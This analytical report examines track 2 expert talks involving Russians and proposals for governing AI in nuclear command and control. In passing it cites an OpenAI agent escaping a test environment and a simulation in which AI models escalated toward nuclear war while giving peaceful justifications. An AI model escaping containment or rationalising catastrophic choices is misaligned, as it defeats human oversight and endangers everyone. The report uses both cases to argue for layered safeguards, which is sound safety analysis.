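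The American Academy of Arts and Sciences runs track 2 meetings for experts and former policymakers from the United States, Russia and China, and has worked with Pugwash on nuclear arms control since 2018. Its *Promoting Dialogue on Arms Control and Disarmament* lists the aims as finding overlapping interests, strengthening strategic stability and avoiding costly arms races, but does not mention AI. The academy also briefs members of the US Congress but describes no similar work with lawmakers in Moscow or Beijing, so the results have a clearer route to American policymakers than to Russian or Chinese ones.

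In May 2023 Pugwash held an online meeting of experts and former officials from the United States, Russia and several European countries. Pugwash (2023) reports that they discussed New START, tactical nuclear weapons in Europe, and what could follow the defunct treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. They did not discuss AI. Some participants thought direct US–Russian dialogue might not be feasible and that a third party should convene it. Many favoured using the P5 process more imaginatively, because China belongs to it. The organisers called the discussion inconclusive.

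GCSP planned a larger meeting with PIR Center, a Russian institute that works on nuclear non-proliferation, at a château near Geneva in June 2023. The agenda, GCSP's *Roundtable on Strategic Stability* (2023), lists Belousov and Anatoly Antonov, then Russia's ambassador to the United States, as speakers alongside American specialists. It includes sessions on arms control, the NPT, the nuclear test ban and outer space, but none on AI. The agenda does not confirm that all the listed speakers attended.

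BASIC held a track 2 workshop in Vienna in May 2024 with non-government experts from Russia, some in person and others online. It was the second of five regional workshops on the future of European security. BASIC's report, *Rethinking European Security* (Vickers, 2026), describes discussions of NATO, climate change, the Arctic and arms control. Participants mentioned autonomous systems as one reason arms control would be hard to restore, but they did not discuss AI as a separate topic.

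Pugwash has kept its recent work on European security separate from its work on AI. A working group in November 2025 discussed the war, the Nordic region and Europe's future order. Alic and Street's *Report of Working Group 5* records that participants considered track 2 dialogue indispensable while official diplomacy was under strain. *Yerevan workshop on the future of European security* (Christiansen and Christoph, 2026) describes a July 2026 meeting where twelve experts designed a longer project on the same theme. Neither report gives the participants' nationalities, so neither shows that Russians attended. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* covers a separate meeting on AI that same month.

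On 3 February 2026, two days before New START expired, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and the Oppenheimer Project held a public online discussion with three American and three Russian experts. AI came up only in passing. In the recording, the Stimson Center's *Trialogue Live*, the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich says Russia worries mainly about the many US and allied capabilities that AI could combine into one system, rather than about any single weapon.

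Stefanovich described such an attack as starting with the United States and its allies destroying a large part of Russia's strategic forces with conventional and tactical nuclear weapons. US strategic nuclear weapons would then hit what was left, and missile defences would intercept anything Russia still launched. One technology he imagined was a hypersonic vehicle that releases small munitions over an area, which then find a mobile missile launcher by themselves. He called this a "boogeyman scenario" and had thought it far off, but he said some people in the United States wanted such a system. He was less worried about Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, because it was still far from being built. American planners could learn from this that Russians may judge a US programme by what it adds to US capabilities as a whole. However, this is one analyst's view, and it was not examined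 in detail at the event.

In March 2024, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) held a meeting about AI, in Vienna and online. Oleg Shakirov presented the Russian perspective on AI in nuclear command, according to VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3*.

Russians also organised talks themselves. While Russia chaired the P5 process in 2023–24, two Moscow institutes, the Primakov Center and the Center for Energy and Security Studies, coordinated meetings of young professionals from the five countries under the auspices of the Russian Foreign Ministry. The Center for Energy and Security Studies also started a dialogue for senior experts and former officials. The Primakov Center (2024) lists non-proliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency and risk reduction as the main subjects, but not AI.

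| Date | Convenor | Russian participants | Main subject | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since May 2022 | GCSP and Friedrich Ebert Stiftung | Experts | European security, the war in Ukraine | Not mentioned |
| May 2023 | Pugwash, online | Experts and former officials | US–Russian arms control | Not a topic |
| June 2023 | GCSP and PIR Center | Diplomats and experts on the agenda | Strategic stability | No session |
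| March 2024 | VCDNP, partly online | Oleg Shakirov | AI in NC3 | Main subject |
| January–July 2024 | Primakov Center and Center for Energy and Security Studies | Organisers and participants | Non-proliferation, risk reduction | Not mentioned |
| May 2024 | BASIC, partly online | Non-government experts | European security | Not a topic |
| November 2025 | Pugwash working group | Nationalities not given | European security | Not a topic |
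| February 2026 | Stimson Center and Oppenheimer Project, online | Three experts | End of New START | In passing |
| July 2026 | Pugwash, Yerevan | Nationalities not given | European security | Not a topic |

### What can keep a Russian expert away

The convenor or its funders may decide not to invite Russians. Caen is the documented case of a convenor doing so, although the Strategic Foresight Group described including Russians as practically impossible and did not mention a rule against it. None of the convenors reports that a funder refused to pay for Russian participants, and some funders clearly did pay. For example, the Polden-Puckham Charitable Foundation supported BASIC's Vienna workshop. These reports are weak evidence of how often funders refuse, because a convenor that failed to raise the money would have no meeting to write about.

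Changes in an institute's leadership are even weaker evidence. SIPRI's governing board had a Russian member in 2020 and none in October 2025. SIPRI's membership lists do not explain the change, and people leave boards for many reasons, so this does not show that SIPRI has a policy on Russians.

Sanctions and payments are another possible obstacle. Convenors usually cover flights and hotels, but they are not allowed to pay a person or institute under sanctions, and a bank may refuse even a lawful transfer to Russia. Visa and Mastercard cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad in March 2022, so a visiting Russian may be unable to pay a hotel bill. Convenors can solve part of the problem by booking everything themselves. The published accounts of these talks include no case of a Russian who missed a meeting because of sanctions or a failed payment.

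Travel has become harder because airlines no longer fly directly between Russia and Switzerland or the European Union, and Russians face longer visa procedures. The participants in BASIC's Vienna workshop proposed reopening commercial airspace and restoring consular services once there was a ceasefire, which confirms that flights and visas were both a problem in May 2024. But Vickers does not report that anyone failed to get a visa, or explain why some people took part online.

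Russian law also lets prosecutors declare a foreign organisation "undesirable", which bans it from working in Russia. A Russian who then takes part in its activities can be fined and, after a repeat offence, prosecuted. No convenor of the talks described here reports that this label kept a participant away, but a cautious institute might still avoid a foreign partner it expects prosecutors to ban.

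The second risk comes from the law on "foreign agents", and it has a well-documented case. In 2022 Russia extended the law to require people who gather information on its armed forces or defence industry that could harm national security to register as foreign agents, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian prosecutor seeks 3 year prison sentence for French researcher* (2024).

The researcher was Laurent Vinatier, a French political scientist who advised the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. The Moscow Times (2026) describes the centre as a Swiss organisation that mediates in conflicts outside official channels, particularly over Ukraine. Russian authorities arrested Vinatier in Moscow in June 2024. They accused him of meeting three Russians in 2021 and 2022 and gathering information on politics and on "mobilisation and military training" without registering, according to *Laurent Vinatier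 is a political prisoner*, published by the Russian human rights project Political Prisoners. Memorial.

Vinatier pleaded guilty, hoping for a lighter sentence, under a procedure that did not require prosecutors to present evidence in court. Outsiders therefore cannot check what he and the three Russians discussed. A Moscow court sentenced him to three years in prison in October 2024, and his appeal failed in February 2025. The French Foreign Ministry's *Sentencing of Laurent Vinatier by Russian authorities* (2025) points out that the European Court of Human Rights had already found that the foreign agent legislation contributed to systematic violations of basic freedoms. Prosecutors later also charged him with espionage. In January 2026 Russia released him in exchange for a Russian basketball player whom France was holding at the request of the United States, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's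 *Russia releases French political scientist in exchange for basketball player in custody* (2026).

The case did not concern AI or nuclear weapons, and Vinatier was a foreigner working in Russia, so it is mainly a warning to convenors who send staff to Moscow. Before the exchange, the Political Prisoners. Memorial project had suspected that Russia was holding him as a bargaining chip. But the project also argues that the law indirectly bans gathering any information about military affairs, even if it is not secret. Almost anything a Russian might say to foreigners about AI in nuclear command concerns military affairs. The convenors have not reported that any Russian was prosecuted for attending their talks. Fear could still lead some experts to decline invitations or to repeat only what their government has already published, and a convenor would have trouble detecting either.

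### How convenors get around the obstacles

Most of the in-person meetings took place in countries outside NATO. Geneva is also convenient because the P5 countries keep disarmament diplomats there. GCSP argues that the need for "neutral and impartial spaces" has never been greater. It has an interest in saying this because it provides such a space, but attendance at its meetings gives the claim some support. Russia does not see Switzerland as fully neutral. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions in 2022, and Moscow put it on a list of unfriendly states. The Russian-run P5 meetings took place in Glion, Switzerland, and in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, which Russians can enter without a visa.

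Spending a few days together in one place helps people speak openly. The programme for GCSP's meeting with PIR Center included dinners and an afternoon of culture, and the early Pugwash conferences similarly left time for walks. But Russians can attend only if they can get a visa and their employer lets them travel. The easiest Russians to invite to a meeting in Geneva are the diplomats who already live there, but they are the least free to depart from official policy.

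Online meetings avoid visas, flights and most payments. They could include younger experts or people from outside Moscow, who seldom receive invitations to Geneva. But participants speaking from inside Russia cannot know who else is listening or recording, and everyone loses the private conversations between sessions. Online meetings are likely to widen participation but make people more careful about what they say, although nobody has compared online and in-person meetings in these talks.

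Experts are even more likely to speak carefully when the meeting is public. During the February 2026 discussion, Feodor Voitolovsky, who directs the Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow, called Russia's offer to keep to the New START limits very rational. When the moderator then asked him when the offer would lapse, he said it was a good question for President Putin and that he himself was "just an irresponsible academic". Rita Guenther of the US National Academies, who has led talks between American and Russian experts for years, told the same audience that some of these subjects also need quiet discussion.

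Anonymity is the usual protection in a private discussion. BASIC and Pugwash reported what people said in Vienna and Yerevan without naming them, so a Russian participant can disagree with the government without having the remark published under their name. The Chatham House Rule does not protect them if another participant informs the Russian authorities. Anonymity also makes the report harder to judge. Some participants in Vienna called the war a "conflict" or a "military operation", the Russian government's own terms. A reader cannot tell how many people used these terms, or whether they agreed with the government or feared it.

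Consulting ambassadors first, as the Normandy convenors did, may make Russian experts feel safer attending if Russia's ambassador knows about the meeting and does not object. The conversations also gave the convenors some idea of official Russian views in 2022, when they had no Russian experts. But the convenors could not question an ambassador as participants in a roundtable would. Consulting ambassadors could also make experts say less, because they may think their government is supervising the meeting. No published account shows that Belousov suggested or rejected any participants.

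The results depend most on whether the Russian participants have links to the state or are independent. People at state institutes know how officials think and can take ideas back to them. Voitolovsky and Stefanovich both work at an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and the Center for Energy and Security Studies has organised meetings for the Foreign Ministry's P5 chairmanship. Experts with such links are good sources on what the government fears, but they have the most to lose by criticising it. Independent experts, particularly those abroad, can be franker but may know less about current thinking in Moscow.

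Participants in BASIC's workshop disagreed on whether the West should offer cooperation to the Russian government or only to civil society, which they agreed was close to non-existent in Russia. If so, a convenor that invites only independent Russians will find few who still live there. The pool of state-linked specialists also seems small. Stefanovich, for example, was on the agenda near Geneva in 2023 and spoke again at the 2026 online event. To learn what Russian experts as a group think, a convenor would need to consult more than the people who usually attend.

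Russian scientists who have left the country and Russians with current contacts in Moscow are useful at different stages of talks on AI in nuclear command. The scientists can explain how a warning system might fail, but only people with those contacts can say whether the Russian government would take a proposed safeguard seriously.

### Whether talks give Moscow legitimacy

One participant in Vienna objected strongly to broader discussions with Putin. According to Vickers, the participant argued that Putin wants the world to see him engaging with other leaders again, and that such engagement would signal that others could overlook what he had done in Ukraine.

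This objection is serious. Russia's president made implicit nuclear threats when he invaded Ukraine. If those threats get Western experts to discuss Russia's concerns, they have worked, and other governments may copy them. The experts who come from Moscow often depend on the state for their jobs, so the government can influence whom the West hears from. They may also use the meeting to spread the government's justification for the war. Participants in Vienna argued about whether NATO's expansion had made an enemy of Russia, and one warned that this story only helps Moscow explain its invasion.

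Another weakness of the P5 format is that it excludes Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s. Alic and Street report a concern that more states will now want nuclear weapons after seeing a nuclear power invade a non-nuclear one with impunity. A Ukrainian could reasonably ask why experts from five nuclear powers should discuss stability among themselves while one of the five is destroying Ukrainian cities.

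The case for talking is that a false alarm is equally dangerous whoever started the war, and that poor relations make each side more likely to believe one. Participants in the May 2023 Pugwash meeting concluded that efforts to prevent nuclear war must be kept separate from the conflict in Ukraine. On this view, suspending talks to punish Russia also endangers everyone else, including Ukrainians.

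Past agreements offer some support for keeping the subjects apart. Christiansen and Christoph cite a study in which all ten risk-reduction agreements were still in force, while agreements limiting military forces had survived less often. They also describe a 1999 agreement on conventional forces in Europe. NATO states refused to ratify it until Russia had withdrawn troops from Moldova and Georgia, and it never took effect. These were agreements between governments, so they are better evidence for separating nuclear risk from other disputes than for holding unofficial talks.

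Experts can do some of the work even when they cannot negotiate. Guenther said that in such meetings each side can learn what the other fears, explain how its own government thinks, and look for solutions in detail. For example, American experts could tell Stefanovich which parts of his scenario they think are unrealistic, and find out which US government programmes make Russians believe it. Some participants in Yerevan argued that without such conversations, each side's most dangerous assumptions go untested.

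Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different kinds of meeting. The objection in Vienna, which was about being seen to engage with Putin, is strongest when Russian ambassadors appear on a published programme and much weaker when a few specialists discuss warning systems in private. Western governments had also already sent diplomats and military officers to meet their Russian counterparts in Dubai, so a later seminar for scholars can have added little to Moscow's standing. The argument from nuclear risk is strongest for talks on a narrow subject, such as launch notifications or AI in NC3, and does much less to justify a general discussion of what place Russia should have in Europe.

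A convenor can therefore answer part of the objection by keeping the agenda narrow and the meeting private. It can also correct false or doubtful claims when it publishes the results. When a participant in Vienna questioned whether Russia attacks nuclear power plants, Vickers recorded the doubt and added a note that Russia indisputably does, citing its seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant. GCSP's talks on European security also include Ukrainians.

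Keeping the talks private only partly solves this problem, because the Russians who can do most to reduce nuclear risk are the ones their government listens to, and Moscow can also use their presence most easily. Excluding them makes a meeting easier to defend but probably less useful.

Neither side has much evidence about effects. Nobody has shown that an expert meeting improved Russia's international position or prevented a nuclear misjudgement. GCSP cautiously suggests that its talks may have contributed to one agreement. Participants had recommended that the United States and Russia remove "bilateral irritants", such as the restrictions on each other's diplomats, and in Riyadh in February 2025 the two governments agreed, in similar words, to consult on this. The similar wording is weak evidence of influence, because American and Russian diplomats were already calling these disputes "irritants"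 in 2017.

The United States put the official strategic stability dialogue on hold in March 2022. According to Voitolovsky, the Biden administration later proposed continuing it during the war, but Russia was not ready to do so in 2022 or 2023. Russian experts were meeting Americans in Geneva during that period. By February 2026, Voitolovsky said, Moscow was willing to start official talks before the fighting ended. If Moscow had mainly wanted the prestige of taking part, it would probably have accepted the earlier offer.

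## Discussing AI in nuclear command and control

Almost nobody at these meetings argued for letting a machine decide on a nuclear launch, and SIPRI's participants were already uneasy about full automation in 2018 and 2019. The Normandy experts began with the familiar principle that a human must stay "in the loop" but soon moved to harder questions about what happens before a leader decides, such as which signals reach a duty officer and how an adviser turns them into a short list of choices. Participants and researchers have made three main proposals: keep neural networks out of military systems altogether, suspend only the riskiest AI models, or accept some uses under strict safeguards.

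### The Normandy meetings, 2023–2024

Public accounts of these meetings come from the two convenors and a funder. GCSP and the Strategic Foresight Group describe their joint summaries as a best effort, not as consensus documents. A view attributed to "the experts" may have been held by nearly everyone or suggested by a few people, and readers cannot tell whether the Russian or Chinese participants agreed with it.

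In December 2023 the experts spent one session on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. According to GCSP's *P5 Experts' Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023), they worried about over-confidence in AI outputs, manipulation of early-warning systems, several AI systems working against each other, and unpredictable risks. They recommended a joint P5 declaration that a human will always remain in the loop, which the UN Security Council could endorse. They also wanted each government to settle its own red lines for AI, for example by rehearsing its responses to certain scenarios. Such a declaration would reassure the public, as the experts intended, but governments could sign it without changing any equipment.

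At the online meeting in June 2024, many participants thought the main problem was the shrinking time a leader has to decide. GCSP also reports a concern about the people who brief the leader. If they use AI to compile their information, keeping the leader in the loop would not prevent a decision based on an AI-generated account of events. Participants also cited research, which the summary does not identify, suggesting that younger people could be overconfident in AI readings and lack the reasoning skills to challenge them.

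Faster analysis could also give a leader more time to decide, but the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group point out that this helps a country most when its rival is slower. If both sides build faster systems, neither gains an advantage, and both may have to leave more decisions to software.

Governments were reluctant to discuss AI in nuclear command and control. The June participants gave four reasons: confidentiality, competition, a belief that the technology was too immature, and denial that there were any risks. Not knowing what rivals were doing increased tension, but a government could only reduce it by publishing information about its own systems, which it had little incentive to do. The participants suggested research into privacy-enhancing technology, which lets parties share or check some data without revealing the rest. The Future of Life Institute adds that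 the five governments were themselves unclear about how they might use AI in nuclear command. Some of their silence may therefore have been due to indecision, which sharing secrets would not resolve.

The June participants still thought a P5 declaration on human responsibility should be achievable, because they believed all five states had already made such statements, either individually or, for the three Western states, jointly. They seem to have been wrong about Russia, since Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, found no similar Russian statement, although Russian experts agreed that human judgement should remain central.

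The December 2024 roundtable produced the most detailed list of safeguards. GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) lists regular audits, protection against hacking and jamming, training for people who use AI, common testing standards, and a channel for rapid contact if an AI system malfunctions. Participants also proposed adding AI to the glossary of nuclear terms that the five governments had already compiled. The convenors acknowledge that the experts expressed several conflicting views.

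### What governments mean by human control

A human is "in the loop" if the system waits for a person's approval, and "on the loop" if it goes ahead unless a person stops it. Governments use these terms loosely, along with "human control" and "meaningful human control". At VCDNP's meeting in March 2024, all four panellists agreed that the P5 regarded fully automated nuclear systems as inconceivable, but the discussion also showed that states mean different things by "human in the loop".

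Promises of human control differ in how much of the process they cover. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice. France, the United Kingdom and the United States used similar language in a joint paper that year. When presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could keep that narrower promise even if software had selected all the information its leader saw.

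Su and colleagues found further differences in what governments say about conventional weapons. Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement. The United Kingdom says the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The United States prefers to speak of human judgement and applies a lower standard to conventional weapons than to nuclear ones. France emphasises a clear chain of command and responsibility.

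Russia's position on AI and nuclear weapons is harder to establish. Su and colleagues list Russia, India, Israel and North Korea as states without a clear official position on the subject. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, said that replacing a human in decisions on nuclear use was "currently impractical", because AI had not been fully studied even for routine tasks. He was describing the state of the technology and made no commitment.

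Standards from the debate on autonomous weapons apply only partly to nuclear command and control. A 2024 UN report on that debate lists what operators need, including sufficient information, the power to limit a weapon's targets and area of use, and the power to interrupt or deactivate it. An operator may be able to call back a drone, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so human control over nuclear weapons has to be complete before launch. Good information therefore matters more than the ability to intervene later.

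China and the United States also define NC3 differently, so a promise of human control over it would cover different people in each country. An agreement that named the functions it covered, such as classifying a missile launch or drafting options for a leader, would avoid some of this confusion.

Some non-nuclear-armed states object to the principle of human control itself. Su and colleagues report that, in closed meetings, officials from these states feared it might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The United States therefore dropped the sentence on nuclear weapons from its 2023 political declaration on military AI when it sought wider support. In December 2025, however, the United Nations General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports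 that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. The United States voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, although it had promised three years earlier to keep a human in the loop.

SIPRI held a workshop on these problems on 16 and 17 June 2025, with funding from the German Foreign Office. Researchers and invited experts discussed how states are integrating AI into nuclear and conventional systems, what red lines they might draw, and how to turn principles into rules. SIPRI's announcement does not list the participants or their conclusions. The October 2025 report by Su and colleagues relies on official statements, policy documents and scholarly writing, so it is good evidence of how governments' positions differ but little evidence of what the workshop's participants thought. Su and colleagues conclude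 that a commitment to human control may offer no meaningful safeguard without working definitions, technical benchmarks and clear accountability.

### Excluding neural networks

Neural networks are machine-learning systems with layers of simple connected units, whose settings change during training. They are used in image recognition, self-driving cars and large language models. According to GCSP's December 2024 summary, the experts said that neural networks should not be used in any military system, especially nuclear ones, because they are unpredictable and "non-deterministic". The experts were more tolerant of rule-based AI, which they thought could support decisions if people could compare its output with other sources.

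The Strategic Foresight Group, which co-wrote that summary, gives a different account of the meeting on its website. It says governments that use probabilistic AI to detect threats or support decisions should have another source of input for comparison. Probabilistic AI gives its results as likelihoods, and in practice this category includes most neural networks. The group would therefore apply this condition to neural networks, while the joint summary applies it only to rule-based software. The most likely explanation is that the participants disagreed, so the summary's exclusion of neural networks should not be treated as the view of P5 experts in general.

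There is still a serious argument for excluding neural networks from nuclear command and control entirely. They can fail on unfamiliar data in ways their designers did not foresee, and a nuclear crisis would produce plenty of it. A complete exclusion is also easy to explain. An official buying software for a command centre could ask the contractor whether it contains a neural network, without having to judge how dangerous it is.

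The stated reasons for excluding neural networks are less precise. "Non-deterministic" is wrong for many of these systems, because a trained network with fixed settings can give the same answer every time it receives the same input. The difficulty is predicting its answer to an untested input. Rule-based software has a similar weakness, because it performs badly in situations its programmers did not anticipate. Excluding neural networks would not have prevented the false alarm of 1983.

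The exclusion is also very unlikely to be adopted if it extends to all military systems. Su and colleagues note that Ukraine used drones with AI target recognition on a large scale in 2024 and 2025. Neither Ukraine nor Russia will give up such weapons during the war. An exclusion limited to nuclear command would be more realistic. Héloïse Fayet of the French Institute of International Relations told VCDNP's meeting that French think-tank experts already agree that France should not integrate AI into its NC3.

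Even the narrower version would be hard to check, for the same reasons as a ban on fully automated command. It would also leave open what counts as part of the command system. For example, an intelligence agency might use a neural network to sort satellite images and send a written report to the command centre. Staff there would depend on the network's output even though the centre itself contained no neural network.

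### Suspending high-risk models

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023), from the European Leadership Network, recommends a more selective approach. The P5 would agree on a moratorium for the riskiest AI models in the most sensitive parts of NC3, but governments could continue to use AI elsewhere.

The proposal came out of a project on how the five countries view the subject. The network commissioned non-governmental experts to survey the literature in China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, and Saltini researched the American sources herself. The experts presented their surveys at one workshop. Analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and company representatives from all five countries attended a second. In two tabletop exercises, they had to decide what to do if they believed an adversary was using AI in its nuclear command.

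The surveys found that all five countries were interested in AI for early warning, surveillance, decision support and secure communications. All five also worried that operators might trust false or manipulated data. But some Russian analysts wanted AI throughout the command structure, while French officials considered the technology too immature to discuss seriously in connection with nuclear weapons. Chinese experts expected AI to remain in a supporting role.

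The evidence is uneven, since Saltini could cite official documents as well as experts for China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but only experts for Russia. Oleg Shakirov wrote the survey on Russia, and Fei Su and Jingdong Yuan of SIPRI wrote the one on China. By March 2024 Shakirov was at an American university. All three know the debates in these countries well, but their surveys depended on what people there were willing to publish.

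The US State Department's arms control bureau funded the project. This could have made Chinese and Russian participants more careful, especially in exercises about how they would react to an American system. It might also have affected the choice of questions. The main recommendation, a moratorium, does not obviously favour the United States, since it would restrict that country, which had been the most open about modernising its nuclear command. Saltini's conclusions are her own, not the network's official position.

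In the exercises, many participants preferred traditional systems to AI for early warning and data analysis. They were more likely to trust AI when it agreed with what they already believed, and younger participants tended to trust it more. Saltini does not give the number of participants, so these are observations from a small number of games, not measurements. People discussing the dangers of AI in a seminar may also be more suspicious of it than an officer who has used a reliable AI program every day for years.

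To decide which models to suspend, Saltini proposes assessing two kinds of risk. Technological risk depends on the model itself:

- how well people can understand the way it reaches a result;
- how many different tasks it can handle;
- how well it performs;
- how much it improves with more data and computing power;
- how reliable it is, including its tendency to produce confident errors, its exposure to cyberattack, and whether people can steer its behaviour.

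Integration risk depends on where and how a government uses the model. Saltini distinguishes light automation of one task, partial automation in which people make the crucial decisions, and full autonomy. She also divides uses by their impact:

| Impact | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring the condition of equipment, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
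| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, detecting preparations for a launch, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

An opaque model could therefore be acceptable for scheduling maintenance but dangerous if used to recommend a response to an attack. This is a clear improvement on rules that treat all AI alike. The method also counts versatility and high performance as sources of risk because, Saltini argues, the most capable models are the hardest to understand and bring new problems as they grow.

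But Saltini leaves the scoring system for others to develop, and does not say how many points each factor should carry or what total would trigger the moratorium. If governments just added up the points, a well-understood and reliable program could receive an acceptable total even if its task was to retaliate without human approval. They would need a separate rule forbidding some uses whatever the score. States would also have to agree on scores for software they refuse to show each other.

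At VCDNP's meeting, some participants objected that mapping risks describes them only at one point in time. Saltini replied that governments could apply the same measures to future systems. The categories could be reused, but the results would soon be out of date, because AI models have improved greatly since 2023 and a government may update a program several times a year. The government would have to repeat the assessment after every important change.

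It is also unclear when the moratorium would end. Saltini's report says it should last until the models are entirely interpretable and their technological risks are solved, but the network's summary of the report says until states have developed and agreed on a comprehensive risk framework. Diplomats might agree on a framework in a few years. Meeting the report's condition could take far longer, since Saltini wrote in 2025 that no technique could make large, complex models interpretable without some loss of performance. Under that condition, a government that signed a pause might find that it had accepted an indefinite ban.

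Some experimental evidence supports classing AI advice to leaders as high-risk. Saltini describes a simulation in which five AI models tended to escalate conflicts, and one model's stated reason for moving towards nuclear war was a desire for peace. The experiment shows that a model can produce a reassuring explanation for a disastrous choice. Much better models have since replaced those tested, so the results are a poor guide to how often current models would do this. The models also chose actions themselves, whereas a human adviser could reject a model's bad suggestion.

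### Accepting some uses with safeguards

Some governments will use AI in nuclear command whatever outside experts recommend. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, describes this integration as already under way. A third approach is therefore to accept some uses and try to prevent a single error from leading to a launch.

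As a safeguard, participants in the European Leadership Network's exercises wanted separate early-warning systems that did not depend on the same AI data. Separate systems are less likely to give false alarms at the same time. Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated, both will give one on the same day about once in a million days, or roughly every 2,700 years. But if the same program processes both sets of data, one fault could trigger both alarms, and the interval could fall to less than three years.

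The Future of Life Institute also suggests research on redundant algorithms, meaning programs that do the same job but are trained on different data. Two such programs are less likely to make the same mistake. But both would have to be trained on simulated attacks, and if the designers of the simulations made similar assumptions, the programs could give the same wrong answer.

The institute also proposes an air gap, or physical separation, between the launch command and the systems for warning and decision support. This would prevent a faulty or hacked warning program from sending a launch order, but a leader could still give the order because of the program's output. Nikita Gryazin makes a related case for layers of barriers in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). He cites the recent incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and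 reached outside systems. He says it shows that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, but not that an AI model could break into nuclear command.

In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear systems for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. This is broader than an audit, which checks whether an AI system meets a safety standard. Su and colleagues cite an American review in 2022 and want future reviews to consider technical failures of AI. In the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), five networks and institutes, including the Grandview Institution in Beijing, backed the fail-safe approach. The Normandy participants had recommended such reviews at both 2024 meetings.

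These reviews have the advantage that a government can start one without signing a treaty, trusting its rivals or showing them its software. Their main limitation is that rivals may not see the results. If Russia reviews its warning system and keeps the results secret, Americans learn only that a review took place, not whether it found a fault or whether anyone repaired it. The December 2023 participants proposed that governments share best practice on such reviews, which could include methods and general lessons without disclosing the findings.

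In a commentary, Gryazin calls for repeated reviews of whether data or outputs could be corrupted, who is responsible, and whether people can still override automated processes. A single review would miss any faults introduced by later updates. Reviewers need access to the system and enough independence to criticise it, because a military department that chose the software may be reluctant to find fault with it.

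### When approval is only nominal

Pugwash examined the human side of the problem at a one-day meeting in Rome on 13 July 2026. The 20 specialists came from computer science, physics, international law, geopolitics and industry. Industry participation had been a gap in SIPRI's early workshops. As with the Normandy summaries, Pugwash presents its report as a range of views rather than a consensus.

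The participants distinguished nominal from meaningful control. A leader who formally approves a recommendation may have only nominal control if AI has selected the information, framed the options or left no time to think. According to Pugwash, control is meaningful only if decision-makers understand the system, can challenge its output, have access to independent assessments, and have the authority and time to reject its advice. Gryazin adds that they must know when an assessment comes from AI.

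These conditions are much easier to test than a promise to keep a human in the loop. A government could run an exercise in which the software gives a false warning and see whether the staff notice, how long they take and whether anyone dares to overrule it. The requirement to understand the system is the least clear. No president will understand a neural network in detail, and its designers do not fully understand it either. It would be more realistic to require that leaders and their advisers know what the system was tested on, how it has failed before and what it cannot detect.

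The Rome participants warned that the time needed to verify an AI system's results could cancel out the time the system saves. For example, if AI cuts the processing of a warning from five minutes to one, but an analyst then spends three minutes checking the result, the leader gains only one minute. If the analyst skips the check, the leader gains all four minutes but has a less reliable warning. Under pressure, people are likely to skip the check, particularly if the software has been right many times before. Researchers call this tendency to accept a machine's output automation bias.

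The participants in Rome also discussed AI companies. Governments depend on these companies for advanced AI, and the companies' descriptions of it influence what officials regard as a threat or a realistic limit. Yet many companies know little about nuclear weapons, and officials are often unfamiliar with how commercial models work. The participants suggested several technical measures that engineers and nuclear specialists could develop together: stronger authentication of orders, interlocks that block an action until certain conditions hold, failures that operators can see and manage, and limits on silent software updates. Limiting silent updates is especially practical, because an audit is of little value if the supplier then changes the program without telling anyone.

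The participants thought that difficulties with verification should not delay agreement on basic rules, including one that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. That is reasonable for a rule almost everyone already accepts, but less convincing for limits that would require a government to give up some military advantage, because rivals that suspected it of cheating would have a reason to ignore them.

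### A warning on its way to a leader

Early-warning systems in the United States are already semi-automated, and Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. To see where the proposals would take effect, suppose that a satellite detects 40 bright spots over an adversary's territory during a crisis. A neural network dismisses 37 as fires or reflections and classifies the other three as missile launches, with 96 per cent confidence.

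An analyst sees only three bright spots, which are actually sunlight on clouds. Radar has not confirmed them, so the analyst forwards the warning with a note saying so. An adviser with two minutes before speaking to the leader asks a language model for a one-page brief. The brief omits the note and gives three options, all forms of retaliation, and the leader chooses one.

A person made the final decision, so the government has kept the promise that Biden and Xi made in 2024. The proposals would have affected the earlier stages in different ways:

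| Stage | Exclude neural networks | Suspend high-risk models | Require independent inputs, audits and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI filter | Removes it, but the rule-based replacement could make the same mistake | Unclear, because analysing sensor data has only a moderate impact | An audit might find the fault in advance |
| Analyst | Sees signals chosen by fixed rules | Depends on whether the filter remains | Can wait for radar, if there is time |
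| Adviser | Loses the language model only if the rule covers office software | Loses it if the brief counts as part of NC3 | Could compare a second brief written without AI |
| Leader | Has no more time | Has no more time | Has no more time |

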